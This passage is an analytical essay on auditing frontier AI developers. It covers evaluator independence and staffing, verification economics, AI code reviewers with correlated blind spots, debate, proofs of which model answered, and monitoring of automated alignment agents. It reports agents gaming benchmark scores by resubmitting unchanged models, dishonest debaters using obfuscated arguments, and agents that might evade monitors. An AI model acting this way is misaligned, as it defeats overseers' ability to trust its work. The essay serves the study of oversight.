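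Cost would not rule out a team of 110. Before computing, the team would cost $51 million a year, about 1% of what OpenAI spent on research computing in 2024. If the evaluators used computing as heavily as the Hugging Face investigators, who used about $22,000 worth per person-day, it would add more than $500 million a year. The total therefore depends mainly on how much of the reading they give to AI.

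JPMorgan's experience also shows that a large team can look in the wrong place. The Times reported that regulators had put no examiners in the bank's chief investment office, in New York or London, where traders were making the bets that lost more than $6 billion. The examiners had the legal power to look there, whereas embedded evaluators at OpenAI would have to ask for permission. This difference in powers seems more important than team size, since a small team with the right to go anywhere can at least change where it looks when it learns something new.

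American law treats most of what examiners learn about a particular bank as confidential, so the public has to trust the regulator to act on it. OpenAI's evaluators see less than the examiners but can publish more, which suits a field where no regulator is there to receive their findings.

People often worry that bank examiners who spend years in the same building will start to think like the bankers, so the OCC normally moves the official in charge of a large bank after five years. Four months is too short for much of that to happen to Apollo's team. But evaluators also have a reason to be gentle from the first day. Wijk and colleagues say that METR depends on good working relationships with companies. While drafting and editing, they were aware that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and this affected some of their judgement calls,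 though they stand by their conclusions. They deserve credit for disclosing this pressure, which will also affect evaluators who don't mention it.

Refusing payment does not remove this pressure. METR takes no money for its risk assessments but does receive access and free use of models, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Access may be worth more than a fee to an organisation that exists to study frontier models. The Gujarat experiment suggests that letting organisations choose who checks them is a large part of the problem, and OpenAI chose all four of its checkers. OpenAI also approves Transluce's staff individually, though it says it screens only for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

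### Finding the evaluators

*Frontier AI Auditing* covers four kinds of risk and three parts of the company. Suppose each of the twelve combinations needed a team like Apollo's once a year. Auditing one developer would then take 24 person-years of work and cost about $11 million in staff time, and auditing five would take 120 full-time evaluators. This estimate is crude, because some combinations would need far less work than others and continuous monitoring would add to the total. But 120 is probably a realistic order of magnitude, and recruiting that many evaluators would be harder than finding the roughly $56 million a year to pay them.

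An evaluator of this kind has to understand how companies train frontier models, and most people who know this learned it by working at one of those companies. The companies can also pay them more than a non-profit can. Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down. A few organisations have been doing most of the evaluation work so far. METR, for example, took part in the Hugging Face investigation, the review of OpenAI's monitoring, the work at Anthropic and the November pilots.

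Measures to keep evaluators independent make the shortage worse. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors in either direction, and OpenAI's protocols for the pilots also include them. If 40 of the 120 evaluators came from developers and each had to wait a year, someone would have to pay them to do other work in the meantime, or they would take different jobs. Secrecy has a similar effect. OpenAI would have reason to be wary of an evaluator who has just seen Anthropic's training methods, but if each company has a separate team, an expert in a rare subject can serve only one of them. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that auditors form consortia so that no single organisation has to employ every kind of specialist.

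The same proposal would use private auditors, both commercial and non-profit, rather than leave the work entirely to governments, which may lack the expertise and be slow to adapt. A non-profit body modelled on the PCAOB would oversee the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation, with the government having the final say on the body's standards. Several auditors could then try different methods, and they would have some freedom to pay what the work requires. The proposal's contributors include staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce, which would gain work from it but also know better than most what the work involves.

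The case for public examiners is that a government can send them in without an invitation, decide where they go next, and charge every developer a fee to fund them, roughly as American banks pay for the OCC. Typical government salaries would make recruitment harder, however, and a public body can lose its independence, as the SEC showed when it replaced nearly all of the PCAOB's board.

A combination would keep the main advantage of each. The government could require audits, guarantee access by law and assign auditors from an accredited list, while private organisations did the work. Random assignment, which worked in Gujarat, would be difficult at first, because auditors of AI companies are few and specialised. If only two teams can study a certain question, for example, one of them may have just finished working for the company's rival.

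### Which duties bind

OpenAI's pilots are voluntary. According to ITPro, the company says they also support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which it and other large technology companies signed in September 2026. The accord has no legal force, but in it OpenAI agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls. Mowshowitz thinks the pilots plausibly satisfy the accord, which mainly shows how much less it requires than Altman had promised. A company can arrange an independent assessment of its controls without letting anyone read its internal messages.

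Under the European Union's binding AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so, if it lacks the information to judge whether the developer is complying or if it suspects a serious risk. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, and fine a developer that refuses. The Commission can use these powers when it sees a reason to, so they don't guarantee that anyone will examine a particular company in a particular year.

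American states have started to fill the gap. California's registry of AI auditors should make it easier to find out who offers audits, but a registry alone does not oblige a developer to buy one. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. These would give outsiders a regular opportunity to look, which the voluntary pilots do not. But a developer could release several models between audits, and even a careful audit may be out of date within weeks.

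## Can AI systems make checking cheap enough to keep up?

Few people can audit an AI developer, and their findings may be out of date within weeks, so AI systems will probably have to do much of the checking. METR and Redwood already relied on AI agents to read the transcripts of the Hugging Face attack. Whether checking can keep up this way depends on how much AI checking costs compared with producing the work, and on how many faults the AI misses.

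### Two cost curves

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, describe a race between two costs. The cost of automating a task is

*c*_A = *H* / (*K* × (*A* + *P*)),

where *H* measures the task's complexity, *K* is computing power, *A* is public knowledge and *P* is private knowledge, such as a company's own records. Doubling the computing power halves the cost. The cost of verifying the result is

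*c*_H = *w* × *t* / *S*,

where *w* is an expert's wage, *t* is the time it takes for the truth about the result to come out, and *S* is the expert's experience. A programming error can show up in milliseconds, while a bad investment may take years. Computing power does not appear in this formula.

A firm automates a task if the cost of automating it, *c*_A, is less than the wage it would pay a person, and checks the result if the cost of checking, *c*_H, is within its budget for checking. As computing power grows, agents can do more tasks cheaply, but the number of tasks people can afford to check stays the same.

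Firms may then use the unchecked work anyway. Suppose a lawyer charges $500 to write a sound contract, and an AI agent writes one for $2. Hidden mistakes in the agent's contract cause an expected loss of $1,000, with $100 falling on the firm and $900 on other people. A lawyer can find and fix all the mistakes for $200.

| Option (invented figures) | Cost to the firm | Cost to everyone |
|---|---|---|
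| Lawyer writes the contract | $500 | $500 |
| Agent writes it, lawyer checks it | $202 | $202 |
| Agent writes it, nobody checks it | $102 | $1,002 |

The firm does best by skipping the check, unless the law makes it liable for more of the loss.

Catalini and colleagues put the total amount of misdirected, unchecked work at

(1 − *τ*) × (1 − *s*) × *L*,

where *L* is the amount of work agents do, *s* is the share that people can verify, and *τ* is how closely the agents follow what people want. With 1,000 tasks, *s* at 60% and *τ* at 90%, this comes to 40 tasks. If agents do ten times as much work and people can verify only 20% of it, it comes to 800.

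Catalini and colleagues also expect expertise to decline, because people become experts by doing the routine work that agents are taking over. They cite a study that found a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI.

### What the result depends on

Part of the conclusion follows from how the model defines verification. If people can reduce a check to a measurable procedure, such as running a software test, the model counts it as execution instead. The remaining checks are therefore expensive almost by definition, and the open question is how much checking they account for.

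The effect of experience on the cost of checking is also unclear. In the core model, wages are fixed and more experience makes checking cheaper. In a later extension, experts' wages rise faster than their experience, so a more experienced expert costs more per check. Each could be true of different markets, but they imply opposite effects when expertise declines. Catalini and colleagues say they have only sketched the extensions.

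The most important assumption is that people do the verifying. If AI can do it, the cost of verification also falls as computing power grows, and the two curves no longer have to diverge. Catalini and colleagues call this an illusion, because an AI checker may have the same blind spots as the agent it checks. Firms would then believe they were verifying more while the agents' work got worse. The model represents this with a penalty for correlated errors. Catalini and colleagues assume the penalty is much greater than 1 but do not estimate it. If it is close to 1, most of the reason for pessimism disappears.

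### A company that doubled its output

Software is a good place to look for the gap, because programmers adopted AI early and keep detailed records. They normally submit each change to a program as a *pull request*, which a colleague reviews before it is merged into the main code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

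| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a reviewer's written comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| Pull requests reviewed by AI | About 19% | About 84% |
| Pull requests merged | 91% | 85% |

He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after the developer adopted AI, and accounted for general trends using coworkers whose AI use had not changed. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by about 1.5, though the estimate varies a lot with the statistical method.

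Total pull requests grew 3.1-fold because the company also had more active developers, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. If the percentages in the table cover the same period as that growth, people commented on about two-thirds more pull requests than before. That increase was far too small to keep up, and the number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose about ninefold.

The amount of checking matches the model's prediction, but the predicted harm did not show up. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and it was no higher among developers who adopted AI. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they stress that such measures miss security holes, outages and code that will be hard to maintain. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold, faster than pull requests in general. Without records of the bugs,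 nobody can tell whether the developers were fixing old bugs or introducing new ones.

AI-written code may also take longer to review. After the target was announced, pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging than others of similar size by the same developer in the same month. They did not go through more rounds of review. However, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-written code needed 11.8% more rounds.

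AI code review alone does not seem to let developers keep up with the volume of code to review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes a survey in which developers reported that AI reviews improved quality and speed, but those who used them had as much trouble keeping up as those who didn't. This is weak evidence against AI review, since the most overloaded teams may be the quickest to adopt it. Neither the survey nor the company's records show how many faults reviewers missed. Researchers could measure that directly by planting known faults in pull requests.

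### AI reviewers

An AI reviewer costs very little, so its value depends mostly on what it misses. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 each correctly judged about 85% of questions on scientific and technological discoveries without help. If an AI reviewer did as well on 100,000 pieces of work, it would give about 15,000 wrong verdicts.

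Some errors are easy to prevent. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) describes an AI judge that failed to flag a bad answer until the researchers showed it the three passages the answer was supposed to rely on. Giving a judge more to read takes a little more computing, but this is still far cheaper than hiring an expert.

Errors that several reviewers share are harder to remove. Suppose all AI reviewers miss the same share *s* of faults, and each independently misses a share *r* of the others. The share that gets past *n* reviewers is

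*s* + (1 − *s*) × *r*^*n*.

| AI reviewers | Faults missed with no shared blind spot | Faults missed with a 2% shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 11.8% |
| 2 | 1% | 3.0% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| 10 | Almost none | 2.0% |

These figures are invented, with *r* set at 10%. A second reviewer is well worth adding in either case, but more reviewers of the same kind add almost nothing after the third if they share a blind spot.

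Real AI systems do share errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. When *n* equally accurate forecasts have errors with correlation *ρ*, their average is as good as that of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. Three such models are therefore worth about 1.2 independent forecasters, and even an unlimited number would be worth only 1.3. People may have less correlated errors partly because each person makes more random mistakes, and forecasting is not the same as reviewing, so the figure may not carry over.

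Choosing an AI reviewer from a different company may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer shared more errors, but *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that AI judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same provider. Even a different type of AI may make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested a cheaper, faster kind of AI judge and found that language models also made nearly all of its confident errors. Some of these apparent errors may be mistakes by the human raters, who did not always agree with each other.

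These findings support the direction of Catalini and colleagues' penalty for correlated errors, but they don't establish its size when AI reviews other AI's work. An imperfect reviewer can still be worth having. In the contract example, a reviewer that costs $5 and prevents half the expected loss would reduce the cost to everyone from $1,002 to $507.

An AI reviewer can also do harm by replacing a better check. Suppose the firm bore $300 of the $1,000 loss. Without an AI reviewer, it would pay the lawyer to check the contract, because its cost would be $202 with the lawyer's check and $302 with no check. Using the AI reviewer instead would lower the firm's cost to $157, so it would stop paying the lawyer, and the total cost to everyone would rise from $202 to $507.

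### Debate between AI systems

Another way to save experts' time is to have two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a judge. Each system looks for flaws in the other's case, which is meant to direct the judge to the few points that matter.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, worked out how much human judgement this could save. Ordinary interactive proofs, with a single prover, lose much of their power when the answer depends on human judgements that the verifier can consult but not analyse. They showed that using two competing provers can overcome this limitation.

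Suppose an AI system writes a legal contract and justifies it in 10,000 steps, each of which a lawyer could judge in a minute. Judging every step would take the lawyer about 167 hours. In a debate, the opponent looks through the steps and points to one it considers wrong, and the lawyer judges only that step. According to the theorem, if a computation takes *T* steps and *S* units of memory, each debater needs time roughly proportional to *T* log *T*, and the verifier needs time roughly proportional to *S* log *T*. The number of human judgements does not grow with *T*. The honest debater can win even if the dishonest one has unlimited computing power.

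The theorem applies only if the systems can write out their reasoning in steps that careful people could judge correctly. They must also be able to predict those judgements, since otherwise the opponent wouldn't know which step to challenge. An argument about whether a company is safe may not break down into such steps. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) points to the known problem of obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest debater makes a case with a flaw that is very hard to find. The honest debater may then suspect that the conclusion is wrong but be unable to show the judge why.

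Experiments suggest that debate helps human judges more reliably than AI ones. The study of scientific discoveries included five experiments with 507 people and more than 40 experiments with language models. Debate improved people's accuracy. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.85% to 90.40% with debate, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.26% to 78.95%, though this could have been due to chance (*p* = 0.068). GPT-5.2's gain is not strong evidence either (*p* = 0.044), since about two in 40 experiments would reach that level by chance even if debate had no effect.

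*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which judges did better with two debaters than with one adviser. The adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time. A real assistant would usually be right more often, so debate may add less in practice.

For now, debate looks more useful for helping experts check more work per hour than for replacing them.

### Proving which model produced an answer

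Customers and auditors usually can't see which model a provider runs. The provider could advertise one model and serve a smaller, cheaper one, or skip part of the training a customer paid for. A *zero-knowledge proof* lets the provider show that a particular model produced a particular output from a particular input, without revealing the model. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) explains that checking such a proof takes little computation, and that most of the computation goes into producing it.

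*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM, a system of this kind, took 388.3 seconds to produce one proof for Llama-2-7B, a small model with 7 billion parameters. Checking the proof took 2.36 seconds. The model needs about 14 billion operations for each token, so a processor that performs 100 trillion operations a second would take about 0.3 seconds for a run of 2,000 tokens. If the proof covered a run of that length, producing it took over 1,000 times as long as running the model again.

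On that estimate, even checking the proof takes longer than a rerun. The proof is useful mainly because the checker does not need a copy of the model, which a rerun requires and which a frontier AI developer would be very reluctant to hand over.

The same paper proposes a much faster protocol. The provider commits to a record of the whole computation, which takes 5.8 milliseconds, and then reveals only the values along one path through the network. The customer can check these in about 12 milliseconds. The proof is larger, at about 3.4 MB compared with 183 kB. Revealing a single path is presumably more like providing a sample for an audit than giving a complete proof, so a provider that altered a small part of the computation might escape detection in any one check. *NanoZK* (2026) instead divides a full proof into small pieces, one or more for each layer of the model. One type of piece took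 about 6.3 seconds to produce, but the tests used layers much smaller than those in a frontier model.

A proof of this kind shows which model produced an answer, not whether the answer is safe. If a model writes a program with a security hole, the proof shows only that this model wrote it. An auditor can still use such a proof to check whether the model a company released is the one it tested, which former staff questioned in OpenAI's case. But a proof about one training run doesn't show that there were no others, so it can't confirm that a company's list of runs is complete.

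### Automated alignment researchers

The most encouraging evidence comes from research on alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as people intend. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 could correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in smaller models, such as deception and agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs. Two of the three researchers are from Anthropic or its fellowship programme.

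Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a training method, applied it for about half an hour on one processor, and received a score based on three to five benchmarks. The evaluation rejected methods that made the model noticeably worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. For all ten problems, the best method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The selected methods mostly still worked in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

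Chen and colleagues also paid 28 experienced researchers to spend up to eight hours each on an idea. On the seven problems the researchers tackled, the agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run and a researcher $150. Five agents working for 6.4 hours would therefore cost about $128, not counting the processors used for training, compared with up to $1,200 for one researcher's idea. The comparison was unequal because the researchers could not test and improve their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and add that researchers at leading AI companies might have done better.

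In a separate experiment, a weaker model improved a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which then scored 65% on a simulated audit of the ten behaviours. The released version, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. Here, though, Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same kind of audit that produced the score, so the result is weaker evidence of a general improvement.

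The agents succeeded on problems where checking already took little work, because people had chosen the benchmarks beforehand and a computer could score each attempt. Even these problems needed several different checks, since the agents' methods did not generalise when they had only one benchmark to improve. Chen and colleagues say their results may not extend to research that is hard to judge, failures nobody has written a test for, or failures that appear only during days of work. They also did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training.

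A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of the cheating agents had resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to get a higher score by luck, and none of the methods the study reported came from cheating. But the monitor and the agents both ran on Claude Opus 4.8, so they may share blind spots, and the true rate could be higher. Chen and colleagues note that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that future agents might.

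### Who checks the checker?

If a second AI system checked the monitor and a third checked the second, the last system in the chain would still be unchecked. People can end this regress by checking a random sample themselves, provided they can recognise the faults.

Suppose AI reviewers approve 100,000 pieces of work, and people re-examine 300 of them, chosen at random, and find nothing wrong. By the sampling formula, they can be 95% confident that less than about 1% of the approved work is faulty. At half an hour per item and $100 an hour, checking the sample costs $15,000, while checking everything would cost $5 million. A sample can also reveal faults that all the AI reviewers miss. If they missed faults in 2% of the approved work, a random sample of 149 items would have a 95% chance of including at least one faulty item.

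The people have to draw the sample from everything the AI approved, without letting the agents know which items they will pick, and draw a new sample when the agents or reviewers change. They must also be able to tolerate the remaining faults, of which there could be up to 1,000 in this example. That may be acceptable for software changes that are easy to undo. If a single fault could do irreversible harm, and the acceptable rate were one in a million, people would have to check about 3 million items at a cost of $150 million.

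People may also fail to recognise a fault. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that this is a serious problem for AI safety research, even if the AI agents doing it are not trying to deceive anyone. Developers train agents partly on human approval, which removes only the mistakes people notice. Agents also make mistakes that a person probably wouldn't. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model that it is being tested.

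Conclusions drawn from combined results are also hard to check. Suppose ten studies all find that a model is safe, but all rely on one assumption that has a 5% chance of being false. Reviewers who treat the studies as independent will be far too confident that the model is safe, even if they find no mistake in any study. Bowkis and colleagues expect research by AI agents to make this problem worse, because the agents share training data and produce more studies than people can compare.

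Human researchers make such errors too, and the claim that AI makes them harder to find so far rests mostly on argument rather than measurement. In many fields, later experience corrects the errors, but Bowkis and colleagues worry that a developer might release a dangerous model before anyone discovers the mistake.

A developer can at least measure what share of faults its human checkers catch by planting known faults in the sample they review, including the kinds that AI agents tend to make. If the checkers catch only 30% of the planted faults and find no others in a sample of 300, the result rules out fault rates above about 3%, compared with 1% if they caught every fault.
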